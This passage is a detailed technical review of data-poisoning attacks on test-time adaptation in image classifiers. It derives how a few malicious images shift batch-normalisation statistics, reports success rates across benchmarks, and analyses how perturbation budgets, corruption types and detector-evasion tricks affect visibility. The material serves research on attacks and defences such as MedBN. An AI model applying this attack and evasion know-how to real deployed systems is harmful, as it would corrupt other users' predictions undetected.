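The gradient in the fifth step exists because the images share a mean and a standard deviation. A single channel is enough to show how this works. For simplicity, let each image contribute one activation to the channel, and leave out the scale, the shift and the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The batch has $n$ activations with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The target image's activation is $t$, so its normalised value is

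$$z=\frac{t-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Let $m$ be the activation of one malicious image. Raising $m$ slightly moves the mean by $1/n$ of that amount. It also changes the variance:

$$\frac{\partial\mu}{\partial m}=\frac{1}{n}, \qquad \frac{\partial\sigma^2}{\partial m}=\frac{2(m-\mu)}{n}$$

The shift of the mean has no effect on the variance to first order, because the deviations from the mean add up to zero. Dividing the second derivative by $2\sigma$ gives the change in the standard deviation, $(m-\mu)/(n\sigma)$. The target's activation $t$ does not move in this layer, so the quotient rule gives

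$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial m}=-\frac{1}{n\sigma}-\frac{t-\mu}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m-\mu}{n\sigma}=-\frac{1}{n\sigma}\left[1+\frac{(t-\mu)(m-\mu)}{\sigma^2}\right]$$

The 1 in the bracket comes from the mean. A larger malicious activation raises the mean, which by itself lowers the target's normalised value. The product comes from the standard deviation. The two effects reinforce each other when the malicious and target activations lie on the same side of the mean, and oppose each other when they lie on opposite sides. If the product is below −1, raising $m$ raises the target's normalised value.

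Wu and colleagues print this formula with a minus sign inside the bracket, but the previous line of their derivation implies a plus, as do the general gradients that Ioffe and Szegedy published for batch normalisation. Anyone who uses the printed formula by hand can therefore get the direction of the change wrong. For example, if the target is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and the malicious activation is 2 standard deviations above it, the correct bracket is 1 + 3 = 4, but the printed version gives 1 − 3 = −2. The error probably did not affect the experiments, because deep-learning software computes such gradients automatically.

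In a convolutional layer with $N$ images and an $H$ by $W$ grid of locations, $n$ becomes $NHW$, and each activation has less influence. But a malicious image supplies $HW$ activations, so their combined weight in the mean is still $1/N$.

#### An illustration with 200 images

As a hypothetical example, suppose that a batch contains 200 images, the benign activations in one channel have mean 0 and variance 1, and the target's activation is 1.5.

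| Malicious activations | Batch mean | Batch standard deviation | Target's normalised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 5 with value 2 | 0.05 | 1.04 | 1.40 |
| 20 with value 2 | 0.20 | 1.12 | 1.16 |
| 5 with value 8 | 0.20 | 1.59 | 0.82 |

In the last row, the 195 benign activations contribute 195 to the sum of squares and the five malicious ones contribute 5 × 64 = 320. The variance is 515/200 − 0.2² = 2.535, so the standard deviation is 1.59, and the target's value becomes (1.5 − 0.2)/1.59 = 0.82.

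The last two rows have the same mean, but five extreme activations lower the target's value about twice as much as twenty moderate ones. The mean grows in proportion to a malicious activation, while the variance grows roughly with its square. An attacker with few images therefore wants them to produce extreme activations. A pixel budget probably weakens the attack by making such activations harder to reach.

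As the five activations increase, the target's value falls toward a limit of $-\sqrt{5/195}$, or about −0.16. The value of every other benign image approaches the same limit, so the channel eventually stops distinguishing benign images from one another. This is useful for an indiscriminate attack.

Raising the target's value is much harder. Five malicious activations can raise it from 1.5 to at most about 1.53, when they are near −0.67. Lowering them further increases the spread and reduces the target's value again. So in a single channel, a few malicious images can easily suppress a strong feature of the target image but can hardly amplify it. A real network has thousands of channels, and the gradient combines small changes in many of them.

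#### From layer to layer

The illustration keeps the target's activation fixed at 1.5. This is realistic only for the first normalisation layer, where each image's activations depend only on its own pixels. Every later layer receives activations that earlier layers have already shifted, for both benign and malicious images.

Wu and colleagues measured where the shift occurs in ResNet-50, which has 53 normalisation layers. For each layer, they compared histograms of the channel means with and without the attack, and did the same for the channel variances. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the contents of one histogram must move to turn it into the other. The distance stayed low in most layers and jumped in the last few, especially in layer 52. This pattern makes sense because the features there most directly affect the choice of class, and the perturbation can grow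 through most of the network before reaching them.

Nguyen and Nguyen's attack backpropagates from the predictions for the victims' images to a malicious image through the batch mean and variance. The loss depends only on the victims' predictions, but its gradient with respect to the malicious image is not zero because all the images share these statistics. If the model uses fixed training statistics instead, the mean and variance are constants. The gradient is then exactly zero, and PGD cannot optimize the malicious image, unless some other part of the adaptation depends on the whole batch.

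### Leaving out the inner update

The optional third step of the algorithm takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to compute how changing a pixel alters the adaptation's own gradient, which is a gradient of a gradient. Wu and colleagues skip this step in most experiments and assume that the scales and shifts stay roughly the same, $\theta_A'\approx\theta_A$, which turns the two nested problems into one. They use this approximation only in the attacker's calculation, and the operator's system still performs the full update in the tests.

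The attack still recomputes the batch-normalisation statistics at every step. If the attacker froze those too, the malicious images would no longer affect the target image's prediction in the calculation. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025), a study of poisoning attacks on models that several parties adapt together, calls the same simplification common practice.

The approximation is reasonable because one small gradient step barely changes the scales and shifts, whereas TeBN and every method built on it replace the statistics entirely. Wu and colleagues tested it by running the attack with and without the inner update against TENT and four forms of pseudo-labelling. The success rates differed by less than 1 percentage point in 34 of the 45 comparisons, and by at most 2.5 points. Neither version was consistently better, but including the update took about ten times as long.

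With this shortcut, the attacker also does not need to know which adaptation method the operator uses. The same malicious images work against TeBN, TENT and pseudo-labelling, because all three recompute the statistics in the same way.

The attack without the inner update works less well when the operator's update is larger. The table gives its success rates on ImageNet-C. "Conjugate" is the form of pseudo-labelling that was hardest to attack.

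| Operator's update | TENT, 5 malicious images | TENT, 10 | Conjugate, 5 | Conjugate, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, learning rate 0.001 | 75.7% | 98.7% | 57.9% | 92.8% |
| One step, learning rate 0.005 | 52.0% | 87.7% | 32.0% | 71.5% |
| Five steps, learning rate 0.001 | 58.1% | 93.6% | 36.0% | 77.9% |

With 20 malicious images, the success rate stayed above 98% in every case. The lower figures do not show that larger updates make a system safer, because an attacker who accounted for the update when computing the attack might regain much of the lost success rate. The higher learning rate also reduced accuracy on corrupted images by about 4 points. Wu and colleagues similarly warn that a defence could look robust only because the attack ignores the parameter update, so they test most defences on TeBN, which does not update parameters.

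Malicious images can do damage through the parameters alone, without changing the statistics used for other images. Wu and colleagues tested this on test-time training, a method that adapts by learning to predict how far the system has rotated each image. Their network used group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image, so one image could not affect another's statistics. They inserted images that they had turned upside down, without any optimisation. With 40 such images among 200, the error rate on benign CIFAR-10-C images rose from 14.5% to 25.4%.

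### Success rates of the targeted attack

In the main experiments from 2023, which set no budget, each batch of 200 images was one trial, with a randomly chosen target image and a randomly chosen wrong label. There were 750 trials on each of the two CIFAR benchmarks and 375 on ImageNet-C. Wu and colleagues report these attack success rates:

| Benchmark | Malicious images | TeBN | TENT | Four pseudo-labelling methods |
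|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 (5%) | 25.9% | 23.2% | 23.2–25.3% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20 (10%) | 55.5% | 45.7% | 45.7–49.5% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 (20%) | 92.8% | 83.9% | 82.9–86.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10 (5%) | 46.8% | 26.4% | 26.1–32.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20 (10%) | 93.7% | 72.8% | 71.6–87.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 (20%) | 100% | 100% | 99.9–100% |
| ImageNet-C | 5 (2.5%) | 80.8% | 75.7% | 57.9–69.9% |
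| ImageNet-C | 10 (5%) | 99.5% | 98.7% | 92.8–96.5% |
| ImageNet-C | 20 (10%) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Chance explains very little of the attack's success. Without an attack, TeBN mislabels about 11% of CIFAR-10-C images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the target image would receive the attacker's label in about 1% of trials.

The attack needs a larger share of the batch on CIFAR-10-C than on CIFAR-100-C or ImageNet-C. The ImageNet-C tests differ from the CIFAR-10-C tests in several ways, including larger images, a deeper network and more classes. CIFAR-100-C better isolates the effect of the number of classes, because its tests use the same image size and the same 26-layer ResNet as CIFAR-10-C. With 20 malicious images, the attack's success rate against TeBN rises from 55% with 10 classes to 94% with 100. This is probably because the network is less sure of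 its predictions when it has more classes to choose from, so a smaller shift is enough to change the label.

TeBN is usually the easiest method to attack. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the attack's shortcut of ignoring the parameter updates that the other methods make. But including those updates did not make the attack on TENT more successful. With 40 malicious images on CIFAR-10-C, its success rate was 83.9% without the updates and 82.8% with them, compared with 92.8% against TeBN. The updates themselves may partly undo the harm, for example by making the network more confident in its original predictions.

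The choice of optimiser does not seem to limit the attack. When Wu and colleagues replaced PGD with the Greedy Model Space Attack on the two CIFAR benchmarks, the success rates stayed within about 1.5 points of those with PGD.

#### What makes the attack easier or harder

According to the derivation, the attacker's share of the batch should matter more than the number of malicious images. Wu and colleagues tested this by holding the share at 10% and varying the batch size from 10 to 200. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack's success rate against TeBN stayed between 55% and 61%, and on ImageNet-C it was nearly 100% at every batch size. On CIFAR-100-C it was lower in small batches, at 75% in a batch of ten, where the attacker controls a single image.

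The attack succeeds more often as corruption gets heavier. Accuracy on ImageNet-C also falls by nearly 30 points between severity 1 and severity 5. The success rate varies with the type of corruption too. With five malicious images against TeBN, the attack succeeded in 48% of trials on brightened images, 56% on pixelated ones, 96% on images with reduced contrast and 100% on images with defocus blur. Wu and colleagues point out that brightness is also the corruption that networks handle best. Each of these success rates comes from only 25 trials, so small differences between corruptions mean little.

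They also suggest that networks with more normalisation layers are more vulnerable if the attacker has enough malicious images. Their evidence is weak. On CIFAR-10-C with 40 malicious images, the attack succeeded against TeBN in 79% of trials on VGG-19, which has 16 such layers, and in 93% on ResNet-26, which has 28. But with 10 malicious images, it succeeded more often on VGG-19 (42%) than on ResNet-26 (26%). The two networks also differ in many other respects.

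Training with heavy data augmentation helped only a little. With 10 malicious images on ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered the attack's success rate against TeBN from 99.5% to 98.4%, and DeepAugment lowered it to 96.0%.

Filtering out uncertain images does not prevent the attack either. ETA is an adaptation method that filters images much as EATA does. On ImageNet-C, five malicious images succeeded in 41% of trials against ETA, compared with 76% against TENT, but 20 malicious images succeeded against ETA in 99.5% of trials. On the CIFAR benchmarks, ETA was easier to attack than TENT. The filter excludes images from the parameter update, but malicious images still count towards the batch-normalisation statistics.

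#### Without access to the benign images

It is hard for an attacker to read every other image in a batch, so Wu and colleagues also tested the attack without that access. They replaced the benign images in the attacker's calculation with random training images and added similar noise to them. In another test, the attacker also did not know which batch would contain the target image. This attacker used identical malicious images so that any number of them could end up in the target's batch, and the counts below are averages.

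| Attacker's knowledge | TeBN, 5 malicious images | TENT, 5 | TeBN, 10 | TENT, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the benign images | 92% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Uses substitutes | 64% | 52% | 100% | 92% |
| Uses substitutes, batch unknown | 60% | 44% | 100% | 92% |

These tests covered only ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise, again with 25 batches, so each trial changes the result by 4 percentage points. The results suggest that an attacker can make up for missing information by submitting more images. Substitutes work because large batches of typical images have similar means and variances.

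The attacker in these tests still had considerable advantages. The attacker knew the model's current weights, took the substitutes from the model's training set, and had the target image, which the targeted loss requires.

### Error rates under the indiscriminate attack

For the indiscriminate attack, Wu and colleagues measured the share of benign images that the network mislabels.

| Benchmark | Malicious images | TeBN, no attack → attack | TENT, no attack → attack |
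|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 (20%) | 10.7% → 28.0% | 10.5% → 27.0% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 (20%) | 34.5% → 58.4% | 33.3% → 54.4% |
| ImageNet-C | 20 (10%) | 47.8% → 79.0% | 45.5% → 75.0% |

The damage is roughly proportional to the number of malicious images. On ImageNet-C, five malicious images raised TeBN's error rate by 9 percentage points, ten raised it by 19 and twenty by 31. In a batch of 20 malicious and 180 benign images, a 31-point increase is about 56 additional errors, or nearly three per malicious image. On CIFAR-10-C, 40 malicious images caused about 28 additional errors among 160 benign images, or fewer than one per malicious image.

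On CIFAR-10-C, causing errors across the whole batch is much harder than changing one chosen prediction. With 40 malicious images, the targeted attack succeeds in 93% of trials against TeBN, while under the indiscriminate attack the model still classifies 72% of benign images correctly. The indiscriminate attack is harder because it needs a single set of statistics that causes errors on many different images, while a targeted attack can use every malicious image to change one prediction.

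### Preserving the other predictions

Adding the penalty for errors on the remaining benign images makes the targeted attack less conspicuous but weaker. Wu and colleagues tested the penalty with 40 malicious images and TeBN. On CIFAR-10-C, a weight of $\omega=0.1$ limited the loss of accuracy on the other images to about 2 points, and the attack still succeeded in more than 75% of trials. The penalty typically lowered the success rate by about 10 points, but by considerably more for a wide 28-layer ResNet.

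Some trade-off between changing the target image's prediction and preserving the others is expected, because every image in the batch uses the same statistics. A change that moves the target image towards a new label also tends to move images that resemble it. Nguyen and Nguyen measured this conflict in their attack, which also combines a loss for success with a loss for preserving other predictions. The gradients of the two losses pointed in opposing directions in 99.9% of the steps.

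Their second loss compares the predictions on benign images with and without the attack, so the attacker does not need the correct labels, which the 2023 version required. They simulate the batch with the attacker's own images and require the perturbations to work across many random mixtures of them, so the attacker does not have to see the real batch.

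## What the malicious images look like

Preserving the other predictions makes an attack harder to notice in the model's output. Wu and colleagues also impose the L-infinity budget so that malicious images can get past a person who inspects the batch, or a system that refuses to adapt to anomalous images.

### The published pictures

Wu and colleagues show two sets of malicious images with a budget of 8/255. The first pairs an ImageNet-C image with Gaussian noise and the malicious image built from it. The second is a grid covering all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3, with each benign image above its malicious version. They describe the malicious images as "almost imperceptible" and say that most of those in the grid look the same as the originals. They do not identify the exceptions, and they report no test with human viewers.

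The grid fits 30 pictures into one figure, so readers who do not zoom in could easily miss fine changes. It also shows only attacks with a budget, while most of the success rates in the previous section come from attacks without one.

### The budget compared with the corruption

The attacker's budget of 8 levels is small compared with the noise in the published pair. In the adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code included in the software library yamle, severity-3 Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.18, or about 46 levels, for images more than 64 pixels wide. This is nearly six times the budget, and the noise changes about 86% of pixel values by more than the attacker is allowed to.

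Suppose the attacker shifts every value by the full 8 levels, in directions unrelated to the noise. The variances add, so the standard deviation of the total change is √(45.9² + 8²), or about 46.6 levels, which is only 1.5% more than the noise alone. In CIFAR-sized images, severity-3 noise has a standard deviation of 0.08, or about 20 levels, so the same perturbation makes the image 7% noisier.

Many other corruptions remove variation from the image. The settings in this table come from yamle's code for larger images at severity 3. The last column is inferred from those settings, not measured.

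| Corruption | What the code does | Likely visibility of an 8-level change |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | adds separate noise to every colour value | low everywhere |
| Impulse noise | turns 9% of values fully dark or bright | low near the specks, higher between them |
| Snow | lightens the picture and adds smeared white flakes | low among the flakes, higher in the gaps |
| Fog | adds a smooth haze and cuts the picture's own contrast to about 29% | high in even haze |
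| Contrast | cuts every difference from the average colour to 20% | high |
| Defocus blur | averages each pixel over a disc of 113 pixels | high, because little other fine grain remains |
| Pixelation | merges pixels into blocks two or three pixels wide | moderate, because the change breaks up uniform blocks |

The contrast corruption reduces a difference of 80 pixel levels across an edge to 16, so a perturbation of 8 levels is half as large as the remaining difference. The attacker adds the perturbation after the defocus blur, so the blur does not smooth it.

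### Why busy backgrounds hide changes

A pattern is harder to see against a background that already varies a lot, an effect that vision researchers call masking. *Effects of target-amplitude and background-contrast uncertainty* (Oluk and Geisler, 2023) summarises classic experiments in which people look for a fixed pattern in random noise. The strength the pattern needs for people to detect it rises in proportion to the contrast of the noise. Experiments with natural backgrounds gave similar results.

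In those experiments, the background contrast stayed the same over a block of trials. Oluk and Geisler varied the background contrast and the strength of the pattern at random from trial to trial, because both vary in everyday viewing. Their results fit a model in which the visual system divides its response to a pattern by the background contrast. If the same holds for adversarial perturbations, a change of 8 levels produces a weaker response in a noisy image than in a foggy one. However, their viewers looked for a known wave pattern in a known place, while a perturbation is unfamiliar and can cover the whole picture.

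*A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* reports that a texture appears fainter as the energy of a similar background texture increases. A perturbation that varies from pixel to pixel resembles Gaussian noise more than it resembles snowflakes, which are larger and smeared, so snow probably hides it less well than noise does.

*Visual masking in natural scenes* measured how strong a small noise pattern had to be before people detected it in patches from 30 natural images. The threshold depended on the patch's complexity, sharpness, brightness and fineness of texture. A perturbation may therefore be invisible in foliage but visible in the sky of the same photograph.

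Colour may also reveal an attack, because PGD changes the red, green and blue values separately, which can produce coloured speckle. *Masking in chrominance channels of natural images* reports that thresholds for noticing colour distortions correlate with the variance, entropy and edge density of the image. Gaussian noise in the ImageNet-C code also differs between the three colours, so it can mask coloured speckle. The flakes and the haze are the same in all three, so they may hide changes in brightness better than changes in colour.

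These experiments make it plausible that noise hides an attack better than blur, fog or low contrast does, but none of them used adversarial perturbations. Confirming this would require showing viewers malicious images with each type of corruption.

### Limits of L-infinity distance as a measure of perception

The L-infinity norm measures only the largest change to any pixel value. A perturbation therefore has the same norm whether dense noise masks it or it sits on a smooth grey wall. The number of pixels changed and the pattern they form don't affect the norm either.

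*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives examples where the distance between two images does not match the difference people see. A slight rotation changes many pixel values by a large amount, but people barely notice it. Removing a few important edges can change what people see even though the distance is small. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that attacks on small CIFAR-100 images sometimes affected human perception in much the same way as they affected the model, despite staying within 8/255. A budget of 8/255 therefore does not guarantee that people still see the same thing in the picture.

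*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found in tests with human participants that no pixel p-norm, including L-infinity, matched their perception of small changes. It also surveyed 32 papers on adversarial attacks and found that 27 used such norms. About half of those 27 did so because earlier papers had, and none provided evidence that the norms match perception.

Two attacks with the same budget can distort images by very different amounts. *VeilLens* (2026) compared two attacks on street photographs at a budget of 8/255, using LPIPS, which measures image difference with a trained neural network. It reports that one attack scored 7.7 times as high as the other, and attributes this to the share of pixels each changed, 99.3% against 61.3%. DIA may change every pixel, so in this respect it is closer to the more distorting attack.

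LPIPS and similar measures are not enough to tell whether people can see a change. *RAID* (2025), which presents a collection of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports an average LPIPS of 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. The paper does not call even the smallest of these perturbations imperceptible, because a low score shows only that the measured distortion is low. The 2019 experiments support this caution, since the structural similarity index and distances inside a deep network also failed to match human perception.

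How visible a perturbation is depends on its pattern as well as its budget. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compares four attacks on models that interpret images and text, all with a budget of 16/255. Ten participants each saw ten images from every attack and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack but only about 30% of those from each of two others. Every image was adversarial and participants had to pick half, so these percentages rank the attacks but don't measure how often people would notice each one.

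Viewing conditions probably affect visibility too. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six election-security experts examined physical adversarial examples and judged by majority vote that an L-infinity budget of 16/255 was imperceptible. People viewing images on a screen have often noticed perturbations half that size.

### Three meanings of "imperceptible"

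A malicious image might be called imperceptible if people cannot tell it apart from the same corrupted image without the adversarial change, seen side by side, if it looks ordinary among other corrupted images, or if a detection program cannot pick it out. An image can meet some of these standards but not others.

#### Side by side with the original

Readers can make this comparison with the published Gaussian-noise pair, and Wu and colleagues base their judgement on it. The L-infinity budget limits the difference between the same two images. The standard applies only to the human eye. A program that has both files can find every altered value by subtracting one from the other.

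This comparison is rarely possible in practice. *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images* points out that people looking for an object in everyday conditions usually cannot compare the same scene with and without it. Someone inspecting a live stream of images has the same problem, because the attacker submits only the malicious version and the inspector never sees the corrupted base image. The inspector has to rely on whether the image looks odd among the others and whether a detector flags it.

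#### Among other corrupted images

A noisy image can look ordinary even if it is far from its original. Suppose someone replaces the severity-3 Gaussian noise in an image with a new random sample. The difference between the two versions has a standard deviation of about 65 levels, far beyond any usual budget. But the new version looks as ordinary as the old one, so an inspector has no reason to suspect it. Similarly, Wu and colleagues report that images with adversarially optimised snow or fog are hard to distinguish from benign ones.

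Blur can instead make a malicious image easier to spot. In a batch of images blurred by software, fine grain of up to 8 levels may stand out even though it is within the budget. Photos from a real out-of-focus camera would hide it better, because the sensor adds its own grain after the lens blurs the scene.

Two viewer tests come close to this situation, although neither used corrupted images. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to judge whether photographs of birds had been altered, showing them one at a time. Participants detected the alteration in over 80% of the images altered at 8/255 and a majority of those altered at 4/255, but did poorly at lower budgets. Detection was easier than it would be in a live stream because participants first saw an example altered at 8/255, and the 50 images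 they judged were ten photographs, each shown in one unaltered and four altered versions.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* reports a much lower detection rate. Participants labelled 25 altered and 25 unaltered images and identified only 27.4% of those altered at 8/255. They wrongly flagged about 7% of the unaltered images. The two tests used different attacks, pictures and instructions, so neither gives a general detection rate for 8/255. They do show that an attacker cannot assume a perturbation of this size will go unnoticed on a clean photograph. The same probably applies to an image whose corruption leaves large smooth areas.

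An attacker can avoid much of the risk of looking suspicious by choosing a suitable base image. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) reports finding no compelling example of a real system in which an attacker would have to make an indistinguishable change. Looking less suspicious often helps, for instance by delaying detection, but an attacker who cannot make a subtle change may still succeed with a larger one or by starting from a different input. In DIA, the attacker supplies the malicious images and can start from a noisy picture if the stream contains such pictures.

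#### To a detector

A program given the exact strength of the noise, and able to separate the noise from the picture, could detect a perturbation that is almost certainly invisible to a person. In the earlier example, the perturbation raised the standard deviation of the noise from 45.9 to 46.6 levels. That increase of 0.7 levels is more than eight times the random variation in the measured standard deviation, which is about 0.08 levels in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

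Real detectors don't have such exact information, because the noise in a camera stream varies and clipping at black and white changes its spread in ways that depend on the picture. An attacker who knew about the check could also defeat it by moving slightly more than half of the values against the noise, which would keep the overall spread unchanged.

Pixelated images are simpler to test. If the system stores them without loss, all pixels within a block have the same value, and a perturbation that varies from pixel to pixel breaks this pattern. Lossy compression would make the perturbation harder to detect, because it also introduces small differences within blocks. Detectors can also examine the entropy of the model's predictions or its internal activations, which a limit on pixel changes does not directly control.

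## How much attack strength the budget costs

An L-infinity budget makes malicious images harder to notice but also limits their effect on the rest of the batch. Any image the attacker may submit under a budget is also allowed without one, so a budget can't raise an ideal attacker's chance of success. How much it lowers that chance depends on how many images the attacker controls.

### Two experiments with a budget

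Wu and colleagues ran two targeted attacks with a budget, both on ImageNet-C. In the first, they varied the budget for an attacker with five malicious images in a batch of 200. Without a budget, this attack succeeds in 58% to 81% of trials, depending on the adaptation method, and with a budget of 32/255 it did about as well. The budget may still weaken the attack slightly, because a success rate near 80% measured over 375 trials has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

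Above a budget of 32/255, the number of images seems to limit the attack more than the per-pixel budget does. Five images supply only 2.5% of the activations averaged in each batch mean. With no limit on pixel changes, going from five images to ten raises the success rate against TeBN from 81% to 99.5%, whereas raising the budget from 32/255 to the full pixel range barely helps.

An attack with a budget of 32/255 is still noticeable. Most viewers in the bird photograph tests described earlier noticed changes a quarter of that size. Wu and colleagues used 8/255 in the second experiment because the altered images looked almost the same as the originals. They kept this budget fixed and varied the number of malicious images. The success rate came close to 100% with 32 malicious images, or 16% of the batch. They reported that an attack without a budget needs 16 to reach a similar rate.

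The budget thus seems to roughly double the number of images the attacker needs, from 16 to 32. The thresholds Wu and colleagues report are all powers of two, so the attack with a budget may have needed somewhat fewer than 32 images. The figure of 16 for the attack without a budget is also high, since ten images were enough against TeBN. The true ratio could be anywhere from less than two to more than three.

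### Trading budget for images

A simple bound shows why extra images can make up for a smaller budget. The first layer of a convolutional network computes each activation as a weighted sum of the pixel values in a small window. Let $w$ be the weights for one channel, and $\|w\|_1$ the sum of their absolute values. If no pixel value moves by more than $\epsilon$, no activation in that channel moves by more than $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. With $m$ malicious images among $N$, the channel's batch mean therefore moves by at most

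$$|\Delta\mu_c| \le \frac{m}{N}\,\epsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

An attacker who has half the budget can restore this limit by submitting twice as many images.

Restoring the standard deviation takes more images, because it depends roughly on the square of how far the malicious activations lie from the rest. In the earlier illustration with 200 images, five malicious activations of 8 reduced the target's normalised value from 1.50 to 0.82. Each time the malicious activations are halved, the number of images needed for the same reduction roughly triples, to 16 for activations of 4 and 50 for activations of 2.

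By either calculation, a budget of 8/255, about one thirty-second of the full pixel range, should weaken the attack far more than it did. Under the bound above, 32 images with this budget can move a first-layer mean only about a sixteenth as far as 16 images without a budget, yet both attacks succeed almost every time. So the shift in the first layer cannot be what determines whether the attack succeeds.

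This is probably because the perturbation grows as it passes through the network. Wu and colleagues found that the batch statistics shifted most in the last few layers, where a small change to the pixels can still have a large effect if the attacker follows the gradient. Later experiments on CIFAR-10-C support this explanation. With a budget of 8/255, the malicious images disturbed the early layers' statistics less than without a budget, but in the deeper layers their activations still moved away from those of the benign images.

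Those experiments tested MedBN, a defence that replaces the batch mean with the median, and also measured how much the budget weakens the attack on undefended TeBN. With 40 malicious images in a batch of 200 at severity 5, the attack succeeded in 83.9% of trials without a budget and in 58.0% with a budget of 8/255. In the same series, 20 images without a budget succeeded in 42% of trials. By interpolation, 40 images with the budget are about as effective as 28 without it, so the attacker needs about 1.4 times as many images. This ratio is lower than the one for ImageNet-C, but that estimate was for near-certain success rather than a 58% success rate, and the networks and image sizes also differ.

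### What else changes the success rate

The severity and type of the corruption and the learning rate of the adaptation method all affect DIA. Wu and colleagues measured these effects without a budget, so their success rates do not apply to images limited to 8/255. The effects may still have the same direction under that limit, and there is later evidence on this for severity and corruption type.

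#### Severity

According to Wu and colleagues, DIA succeeds more often on heavily corrupted images because the network is less confident, so a smaller shift in the statistics can change a label. The same reasoning should hold when a budget keeps the shift small.

Nguyen and Nguyen found the same trend with a budget of 16/255. Their attack changes the label of any image that carries a trigger, a pattern the attacker chooses. With a faint wave pattern as the trigger and TENT as the adaptation method, the attack success rate on CIFAR-100-C rose from 55% at severity 1 to 77% at severity 5. On CIFAR-10-C, where there was less room for improvement, it rose only from 87% to 91%.

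#### Corruption type

The table compares attack success rates for eight of the 15 corruptions. The DIA columns show attacks on TeBN with no budget. The last two columns show Nguyen and Nguyen's attack on TENT with a budget of 16/255 and the wave trigger.

| Corruption | DIA, ImageNet-C, 5 images | DIA, CIFAR-10-C, 20 images | 16/255, ImageNet-C | 16/255, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 48% | 38% | 84% | 76% |
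| Pixelation | 56% | 44% | 93% | 87% |
| Elastic transformation | 56% | 56% | 92% | 93% |
| Snow | 72% | 58% | 99% | 86% |
| Fog | 88% | 60% | 98% | 95% |
| Gaussian noise | 92% | 68% | 100% | 89% |
| Contrast | 96% | 62% | 100% | 97% |
| Defocus blur | 100% | 44% | 100% | 91% |

Nguyen and Nguyen control half of the batch, compared with 2.5% or 10% in the DIA columns, so their higher rates do not mean that a budget helps the attacker.

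Brightness is the hardest corruption to attack in all four columns. On ImageNet-C, the rest of the order is also similar with and without a budget. Pixelation and elastic transformation are the next hardest, and noise, low contrast and defocus blur are the easiest. This is good evidence that a ranking measured without a budget is still useful for bounded attacks on the same benchmark.

The ranking of corruptions differs between benchmarks, though. Defocus blur is the easiest corruption for DIA on ImageNet-C but one of the hardest on CIFAR-10-C, where impulse noise is the easiest at 76%. Both the blur settings and the networks differ between small and large images, so a blur result on one benchmark is weak evidence about blur on the other.

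Each figure in the first column comes from only 25 trials, so a measured rate of 48% is compatible with a true rate between about 30% and 67%, and a measured rate of 88% with one between about 70% and 96%. Brightness and defocus blur clearly differ, since 25 successes in 25 trials imply a true rate above roughly 87%, but fog and contrast may not. The DIA results on CIFAR-10-C use 50 trials per corruption, which narrows these ranges by only about a third.

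A budget could also change the order of the corruptions by helping the attacker more on some than on others. Eight levels are a larger share of the remaining contrast in a foggy picture than in a noisy one. On CIFAR-10-C, fog ranks higher in the bounded attack than in DIA, and Gaussian noise ranks lower. But the trigger also has a fixed strength, so it too stands out more in a low-contrast picture. When Nguyen and Nguyen used corner patches as the trigger instead, success was only about 4 points higher on foggy images than on images with Gaussian noise, so the budget itself may have little to do with the difference.

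#### Learning rate

DIA also succeeds less often when the adaptation method learns faster, as the earlier results for TENT and one form of pseudo-labelling showed. Across TENT and all four forms of pseudo-labelling, raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.005 had the following effect on ImageNet-C:

| Malicious images | Fall in attack success rate across the five methods |
|---|---|
| 5 | 21 to 27 points |
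| 10 | 11 to 21 points |
| 20 | 0 to 2 points |

The effect disappears once the attacker has more images than the attack needs. A budget reduces the influence of each image, so an attacker with ten bounded images may have about as much influence as one with five unbounded images, and a faster learning rate would then do more harm. This is an inference, since Wu and colleagues tested different learning rates only for attacks without a budget.

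### Budgets in later studies

Later attacks use a wide range of budgets, and few experiments vary only the budget. Most of these attacks are grey-box, meaning the attacker knows only the model's architecture and initial weights. Su and colleagues used a protocol called RTTDP to test their own attacks and an adapted version of TePA, an earlier attack that maximizes the model's uncertainty about the malicious images. Nguyen and Nguyen adapted the Feature Collapse Attack, published in 2025, to compare it with their own. The table gives the settings of these adapted versions, not of the original attacks.

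| Attack | Budget | Severity | PGD steps | Attacker's share | Effect of changing the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIA, bounded tests by Wu and colleagues | several, mainly 8/255 | 3 | 500 | 2.5% and upwards | 32/255 performs about as well as no budget |
| DIA in the MedBN experiments | none, or 8/255 | 5 | 100 | 20% | success falls from 83.9% to 58.0% at 8/255 |
| RTTDP attacks by Su and colleagues | 0.3, about 77/255 | 5 | 40 | 50% | tested only indirectly, through the number of steps |
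| TePA, adapted by Su and colleagues | 0.3, about 77/255 | 5 | 40 | 50% | one budget only |
| Feature Collapse Attack, adapted by Nguyen and Nguyen | 16/255 | 1–5 on CIFAR, 3 on ImageNet-C | 500 | 50% | one budget only |
| Trigger attack by Nguyen and Nguyen | 16/255 | 1–5 on CIFAR, 3 on ImageNet-C | 500 | 50% | success falls at 8/255 and again at 4/255 |

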